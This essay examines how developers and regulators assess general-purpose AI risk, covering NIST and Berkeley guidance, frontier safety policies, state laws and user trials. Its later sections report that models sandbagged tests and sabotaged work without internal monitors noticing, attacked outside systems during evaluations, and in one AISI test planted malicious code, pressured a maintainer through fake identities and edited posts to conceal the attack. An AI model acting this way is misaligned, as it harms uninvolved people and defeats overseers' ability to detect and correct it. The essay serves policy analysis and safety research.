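Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have adapted NIST's 2023 framework for developers of general-purpose models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) goes through the framework's outcomes and explains what each requires of them. This guidance is also voluntary.

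Under Map 1.1, the invented developer had to leave the users and settings mostly blank. Barrett and colleagues want it to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses there, beyond any intended purpose or even if there is none. "Uses" covers people who mean no harm. Among the factors that could lead to severe harm, the researchers list bias that affects large numbers of people in the same way, such as bias in one model that fifty agencies use to rank applicants. They also mention a suicide reportedly linked in part to conversations with a chatbot.

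In the profile, Barrett and colleagues also repeat NIST's advice to include plugins, which connect a model to other software, when documenting downstream impacts. They point out that other programmers can turn a plain language model into a partly autonomous agent by running it in a loop with goals they set. A developer that tests its model only in a chat window therefore misses a foreseeable use. They recommend limiting a model's internet access if it has dangerous abilities.

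Barrett and colleagues give two pieces of advice that would have helped in the invented case. They want the team that lists uses to include people from marketing and sales as well as engineers, lawyers and outsiders. Sales staff hear what customers hope to do with a product, often before anyone writes it down. They also assign each risk-management task to whichever organisation has enough information or ability to do it, or substantially more than the others. The developer would then test how its model responds to distress, and the app maker would write instructions for its own learners.

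Berkeley's version 1.1 dates from January 2025. The university has since published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile argues that model-centred approaches cannot adequately address agents, which make decisions independently. If so, the list of foreseeable integrations matters even more for agents than for chat models.

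### What counts as foreseeable

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "reasonably foreseeable". The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse by referring to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", which doesn't settle what counts as foreseeable or who has to foresee it. The word "reasonably" suggests that the standard is what a careful developer would have foreseen, so a developer would not be excused just because it never considered a particular misuse.

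The developer first decides which uses to anticipate. The AI Office can disagree, and it can use its new powers to check the developer's work. Because the Office receives reports from several developers, it will probably judge foresight partly by comparing them. If four developers describe recruiters connecting models to email and a fifth doesn't, the fifth will likely have to explain the omission.

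What is foreseeable also changes over time. Once Barrett and colleagues had published their list in January 2025, no large developer could plausibly call a user's suicidal crisis unforeseeable. Similarly, once any incident appears in a public database, others like it become harder to call unforeseeable. An official judging a decision after an accident should therefore ask what evidence existed on the day of release, since almost anything looks predictable afterwards.

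Parts of the Code reward developers for not investigating how their models are used, because each discovery brings more work. The duty to test integrations used with similar models covers only those "known to the Signatory". A signatory describes how companies have built its model into systems only as far as it is aware of this, so one that never asks its customers what they are building can truthfully report that it doesn't know. Signatories update their reports after becoming aware of a reason to do so. A signatory can also avoid some duties, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. One condition is that the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario.

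Other provisions reduce this incentive. Signatories must actively search for information and run open-ended tests, meeting at least the state of the art in testing. They can treat a model as similarly safe only after completing risk identification, and only if it scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that add no material risk. A company that skipped the search would have to either admit this in its report or conceal it.

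A signatory would find it hard to justify overlooking a whole class of risk, but could fairly easily justify not knowing what particular customers do. The Code's preamble recognises the value of agreements to share information with downstream providers, but no measure obliges a signatory to ask its largest customers about their plans before release. Such a duty would take little effort to meet and would make it harder for signatories to benefit from not knowing.

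### Objections from industry, and what organisations do in practice

In comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, from July 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association argued on behalf of nearly 400 members that the draft overestimated developers' ability to identify misuse, given how much models vary (SIIA, 2024). It said the risk depends heavily on who uses a model and how, so guidance should cover the whole value chain and avoid "unrealistic expectations of developers". It also wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if no technical method for them existed.

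Lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into statutes, such as Colorado's AI law, and SIIA worried that this could make a voluntary practice compulsory even though nobody could fully carry it out. It also feared that attackers could use detailed public accounts of misuse risks as a guide.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) proposed separating predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from context-dependent ones, such as those of chatbots. This distinction helps in deciding where tests before release will work best. But the risks of chatbots are also partly predictable, and a developer that classified them all as context-dependent might stop looking for them.

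NIST accepted some of the criticism. In the second draft, it explained marginal risk more fully, adapted the advice for developers of open models, and added long appendices on testing and on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It also described what cloud companies, app makers and others along the supply chain should do. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the expanded supply chain guidance in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

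SIIA is right that developers can't identify every misuse, and that calling an immature method a standard practice could mislead people. Its argument about the value chain is weaker when a model's developer holds information that others need. SIIA also observes that developers of open models have less control over how people use them. This makes some duties impractical, but it also makes foresight more important, because developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

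Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, which is more troubling for those who trust in foresight. Marta Ziosi helped lead one of the working groups behind the Code, so she is not an opponent of such lists. The finding suggests that developers could foresee more than they do, which supports making them try. But it also means that an assessment nobody checks may contain little foresight.

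Defenders of the Code can reply that the finding covers organisations in general, most of which have no duty to write scenarios, while signatories must write them and describe the process in their reports to the AI Office. Those reports should eventually show whether the duty makes a difference. To help find out, developers could follow the recommendation in NIST's draft to compare their past predictions with what happened after similar models came into use. Publishing the comparisons would show outsiders which uses a developer had foreseen, which it had missed, and whether its predictions were improving.

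## Judging the model by its capabilities: frontier safety policies

A developer that checks its past predictions against how its models were used will find uses it didn't predict. In their published frontier safety policies, several developers try to avoid relying on such predictions for the most severe harms. They work out what ability a harm would require and test whether the model has it. If it doesn't, they don't need to know who will use the model or where.

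Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Later that year the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, advised developers to set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies with capability thresholds in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

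### From a severe harm to a release decision

OpenAI applied every step of the method to its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. A developer starts by choosing harms severe enough to justify the effort. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, these are harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids could qualify.

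The developer then names the ability that the harm would require and sets a threshold for it. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

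Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser, and it found a way to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

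A model's capability level determines which safeguards OpenAI requires. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

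On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development, concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released it two days later with stronger safeguards. Crossing even the highest threshold therefore delayed the release by weeks at most. OpenAI never needed a list of what its customers would do with the model.

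### Why an inability covers every use

Frontier safety policies are based on the idea that if a model cannot do something even when skilled testers push it, no user in any setting can get it to do that thing. The developer can then rule out the related hazard without knowing how the model will be used, just as the maker of a kettle that cannot heat water above 40 degrees can rule out scalding without knowing who will use it or where.

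If a harm requires an ability that the model lacks, the model adds nothing to the probability of that harm in any context. Its contribution to the sum over contexts for that harm is therefore zero, regardless of how many uses there are, how severe the harm would be, or whether anyone has listed the contexts. This holds even for the 10,000 unlisted sessions in the earlier example.

Arguing that a model is unable to cause a harm provides more assurance for the information it requires than any other approach to unknown uses. This argument also avoids most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to judging a model without a context. It works for harms that require something rare, such as expert knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but not for harms that require only common abilities, such as phishing.

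### What developers have to assume

The argument assumes that the developer's list of harms is complete, that its testers push the model as hard as users will, and that the model's abilities do not grow after release.

Frontier safety policies deliberately cover only a few extreme harms. A model that cannot attack a power grid may still rank job applicants unfairly, and such harms need separate treatment. Even for a harm that its policy covers, a developer can overlook an ability that contributes to it. For example, criminals can enter a hospital's network by exploiting a software flaw or by phoning an employee and asking for a password. A developer that tests only the model's skill with software can rule out only the first route.

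Pushing a model hard enough is difficult because one success proves that it has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the testers had stopped every run after five hours, they would have recorded 12 failures.

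Even 12 genuine failures would have proved little, because a model that succeeds 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 12 independent attempts in a row. To rule out a success rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. That rate would matter to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

A model may also deliberately underperform in evaluations. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra that the model could do this under adversarial testing without its monitors noticing. If a model did so unprompted, its developer would underestimate what users could get from it.

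A model's abilities can also grow after release, as companies attach tools to it, users discover better prompts, and people train open-weight models further. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 29 September it added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's testing, to cover "dots", a new product consisting of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI could assess this change because it built dots itself, but it would have less warning if a customer built something similar.

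Developers partly compensate by leaving a margin. They can treat a model as dangerous when they can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did in August, and repeat the tests after major changes. A margin works well for a model far below the threshold. The chat model in the invented case might fail at the first steps of an attack on a company network, and no likely plugin would make it an expert. A margin is least reliable for models just below a threshold, where a small improvement could push them over it.

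### When the model has the ability

The institute's results rule out the argument that either Astra model is safe because it lacks the capability to do harm. Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and that an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

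The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. These conditions matter a great deal for estimating the chance that a criminal could break into a particular company. But the argument from inability still fails, because the Critical level is defined by what a model can do without its safeguards.

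Safety now depends on the safeguards that keep people from misusing the ability. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added programs that detect misuse, and made the model refuse more requests from accounts considered risky. In one set of tests that used tricks to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the detection programs should catch some that the model lets through. Even so, a refusal rate means little unless readers also know how many times an attacker can try. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in another test, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a whole series of attacks.

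OpenAI must also guard against a model that does damage without a malicious user. In July 2026, its agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later placed tempting targets around difficult tasks to see whether models would attack them instead of doing the work. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI has since added a statement to the system card that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

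For Astra's release, OpenAI therefore added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computation for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. However, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors check, and in adversarial tests it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors did not detect.

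### Access brings the context back

Developers can also give different people different versions of a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions of GPT-5.6 answered requests for advanced cybersecurity work:

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Version for defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme | 2% |
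| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

A user of GPT-5.6-Cyber could therefore get answers to about 63 times as many of these requests as a user of the standard model. The developer again has to know who is asking and why, which the argument from inability had made unnecessary. OpenAI also allows companies such as IBM and Cisco to build its cyber models into security products and use them in work for clients. Their customers may be several steps removed from anyone OpenAI has checked.

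OpenAI first limited advanced cyber work with Astra to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders use these to persuade software makers to fix flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also expects the safeguards to interrupt some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

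A safety case is one way to argue that such arrangements are good enough. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a specific deployment context". A safety case for release to a few hundred vetted testers would not cover a public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and published early guidelines for training runs.

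### How four developers' policies differ

OpenAI has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses these three categories. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI adds a category if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Nobody can set a threshold for a harm they can't measure, but this requirement keeps poorly understood dangers off the list.

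A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code of Practice. Both risks are among the four that the Code's signatories must always assess, so regulation has widened the set of harms that OpenAI formally addresses.

In November 2026 OpenAI added rules that depend less on particular harms. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use, and external release, with different protections at each stage. During research, models train without internet access, and OpenAI can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.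 Cutting off the internet gives some protection against dangers that nobody has named, because it limits what a model can reach whatever it tries to do.

OpenAI deals with most other harms outside these frameworks. For example, it tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm, in which no single message may reveal the danger. It reports large improvements over earlier models. These tests draw on how people already use its products. They could help learners who confide in the language app, but a poor result would not count as crossing a capability threshold.

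Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. It also has one for AI that could automate research in key fields, which Anthropic currently applies to AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

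Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for deception. Because reliance and access depend on how a model is used, Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds. A model could cross this one without changing if a government department connected it to enough confidential files, and Anthropic would not know unless it learned of the department's decision.

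Anthropic has also made its actions depend less strictly on capability thresholds. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

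Anthropic now relies mainly on published risk reports instead of fixed tests, and uses them to argue that a model's benefits justify its risks. Reports suit unknown uses better than a short list of tests because they can discuss anything. That flexibility also makes it easier for Anthropic to reach the conclusion it prefers, so its plans for outside review are important.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. That version also took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. In its first *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring them about.

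| Policy | Harms or abilities with thresholds | How the developer adds more | Harms outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework and November 2026 system card | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Judges candidates against five criteria | Usage rules and separate safety tests |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Revises the policy, with five versions from February to July 2026 | Usage policy and research on effects on society |
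| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Revises the framework as research develops | Google's wider safety practices |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber, chemical and biological | Explores possible threats with outside experts | Its wider AI governance programme |

In all four policies, other rules apply to uses outside the list, and none of them ties a particular test result to a decision about release. For an ordinary harm such as an unfair ranking, the developer again has to anticipate how the model will be used.

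### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Meta asks what a model uniquely enables, which is a strict version of marginal risk, the added risk that developers also estimate under NIST's misuse guidance. If a criminal can find the same instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Developers have good reason to consider this, because withholding such a model would deprive honest users of it and do little to stop the criminal.

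The difficulty is choosing the baseline to compare the model with. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model makes a certain attack 20% more likely to succeed than it was with the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully report a modest marginal risk, but after the fifth release the attack is about two and a half times as likely to succeed as it was at the start.

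A fixed baseline prevents a developer from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined a High level of biological capability relative to the tools available in 2021.

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that it goes out of date. If an equally capable model is already free to download, restricting a new one may prevent very little harm. Anthropic gives a related reason for its 2026 policy change, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. In its April 2025 text, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

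Anthropic's argument is plausible for any single company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and thinks third parties should probably govern all the leading developers. In the meantime, it would help if developers reported both the increase over a fixed year, which shows how far the danger has grown, and the increase over what is available now, which shows what withholding the model would achieve.

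### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer could instead set a limit on risk itself, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. It might, for example, refuse to release a model if doing so would raise the yearly chance of an attack that killed 1,000 people by more than one in 10,000. Such a limit addresses what the public cares about and allows comparisons between different dangers. Unlike a capability threshold, it also accounts for how many people will have access to the model.

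Schuett and colleagues advised NIST against basing release decisions on comparisons of risk estimates with risk thresholds. In their comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, they asked it to allow other kinds of threshold, including ones that combine a model's capabilities with adequate safeguards. The main reason, given in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably enough.

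To estimate the chance of a biological attack, for example, a developer would multiply the number of people who want to carry one out by the share who would use the model, the share of those who would get past its safeguards, and the share of those who would then succeed. If each of these four figures could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of 81. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose convenient figures that no one could prove false, but it would have more trouble explaining away a test in which the model broke into a network.

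Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A developer would start from a tolerable level of risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds for its decisions. This is sensible while a model remains below the capability threshold, but once the model is above it, the threshold can't help the developer choose between ways of releasing it. GPT-6 Astra is Critical whether OpenAI gives its full capabilities to 50 testers or 50 million customers, so anyone choosing between those releases needs at least a rough estimate of the risk.

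### Laws that require a published framework

Developers wrote these policies voluntarily, but GovAI notes that they have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law lets developers choose the thresholds themselves.

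SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act also covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A developer that operates in both states will in practice have to meet New York's shorter deadline.

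Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results.

These laws cover harms as extreme as those in the policies. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from such a risk, injuries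 caused by loss of control or by theft of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. If a learner died by suicide after a conversation with the language app, the model's developer would ordinarily have no duty under SB 53 to report the death.

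## Do tests before release predict harm in use?

After testing a model, a developer still has to work out what the results mean for people outside the laboratory, such as a learner who confides in the language app. People who judge risk by use expect different things from those results than people who judge it by capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that tests of a model on its own will predict harm poorly, because harm depends so much on users, tools and surroundings, and that the size of the error should vary between settings. Frontier safety policies use the argument from inability, which relies on a narrower prediction that if skilled testers can't get a dangerous ability out of a model, ordinary users can't either. Such a test sets a ceiling on what people can do with the model but doesn't estimate how often they will do it. Both predictions could be right. Trials in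 which people use models are mostly relevant to the first, and changes to models after release are mostly relevant to the second.

### Medical advice, with and without a patient

In the best-known trial, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with doctors to write scenarios about ten medical conditions. They posted their results in 2025 and published them in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Models given the scenarios directly identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. Among the 1,298 members of the public in the randomised trial, those who used the same models identified the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

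A developer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected a wrong answer in about 5% of cases, but the share among real users was over 65%. The gap was much smaller when the question was what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or waiting. The models alone chose the right action in about 56% of cases, compared with about 44% for people using them. So even within one trial, with the same models and volunteers, no single adjustment to the laboratory scores would have predicted users' results.

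Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the chatbots in this trial did not help people make better decisions than other methods, such as an ordinary internet search. The trial therefore showed that a benefit predicted by the laboratory scores did not appear, not that chatbots made people worse off. A wrong answer in the trial was not an injury, and people without a chatbot also made mistakes.

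One explanation is that medical test questions leave out the work of choosing the relevant symptoms and describing them clearly, because the question writer has already done it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". Real patients may be vague, play down a symptom or ask about the wrong thing, and a model that answers finished questions well may never have had to handle this.

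The models in the trial were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All three date from the spring of 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a patient would get from a model released this autumn, which may be better at asking for missing details. The more lasting lesson is that the two kinds of test can produce very different results, and that a developer can't measure the difference without involving people.

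Two randomised trials from 2026 show how much the users and the task matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. It probably helped that medical students know which findings to report.

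*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small pilot, also with medical students, in which teams handled simulated emergencies. Access to a model improved neither speed nor accuracy. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose the wrong answer. Members of the teams with a model talked to each other less and often left decisions to the model. The researchers also noticed factual errors, particularly when students wrote in Finnish, but did not measure them systematically. A developer that had tested only in English, with one calm user at a time, would have been unlikely to find any of these problems.

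### Novices in a biology laboratory

The gap between a model's knowledge and what people achieve with it also matters for severe risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had to guess how much of a model's knowledge a novice could put into practice.

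Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of practical laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

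This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline figures make it seem. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. Too few people finished the series for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion. The study also can't show what novices could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

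Both this trial and the Oxford one support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In both, the model looked more useful when tested alone than it proved when people used it. A test of the model alone therefore overstates what most users will achieve. That error is on the side of caution when the ability is dangerous, but it is a hazard when the ability is helpful, because a hospital may see a high score and rely on a tool that its patients can't use well.

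### Ability that grows after release

Tests before release fail to predict a ceiling if users can do more with a model than its testers did. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of how much more in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better or having it choose the best of several answers. To compare techniques, they estimated how much extra computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques matched the effect of increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Any further training a technique required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

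Those figures describe older models, and developers now build many of the techniques into models before release. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from work after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computation when it answers. Users still control some of this. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in mid-2026 that raising the computation limit in its tests of AI agents changed both the agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A user who allows more computation than the testers did may therefore be able to do more with the same model.

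Further training can also weaken safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid much of its safety training. Training on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards too, though less. The makers of the language app could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident if they trained their model on recorded lessons. The developer's tests of how the model responds to distress would then describe a version that learners no longer use.

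Developers of open-weight models can try a more thorough method, removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this method worked and was selective in protein models, but that its effect would not necessarily last if someone downloaded the model and trained it further. A test that finds no dangerous knowledge in such a model is accurate at release, but someone with the right data may be able to restore that knowledge later.

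A ceiling therefore applies only to a model together with the tools, computation and training that the testers used.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI encountered a different kind of failure when it tested hacking ability in July 2026. It asked AI agents to find protected data in a simulated network and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they had the tools a human attacker would have, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

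UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a public project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI staff noticed the activity only because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

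AISI had given the agents open internet access in earlier tests, after judging the risk acceptable with older models. It acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. Both the EU's Code and NIST's misuse guidance rely on experience with earlier models, which was a poor guide here. The test was also itself a context of use, with a hazard that its designers had not listed.

UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The public could not access the models in this configuration, so the figure of 9 in 43 does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary use.

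### What a model answers and what it does

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. During a long task, an agent regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue working.

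After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued working, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. With that section, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. An added instruction can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour without making it reliable.

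Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. It was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, a developer that tested its model's judgement by asking it questions would have learned little about how it behaves when given a task. Many tests of general-purpose models rely on questions because they are easy to ask and mark.

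The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking tasks to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason for not trying that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
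| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

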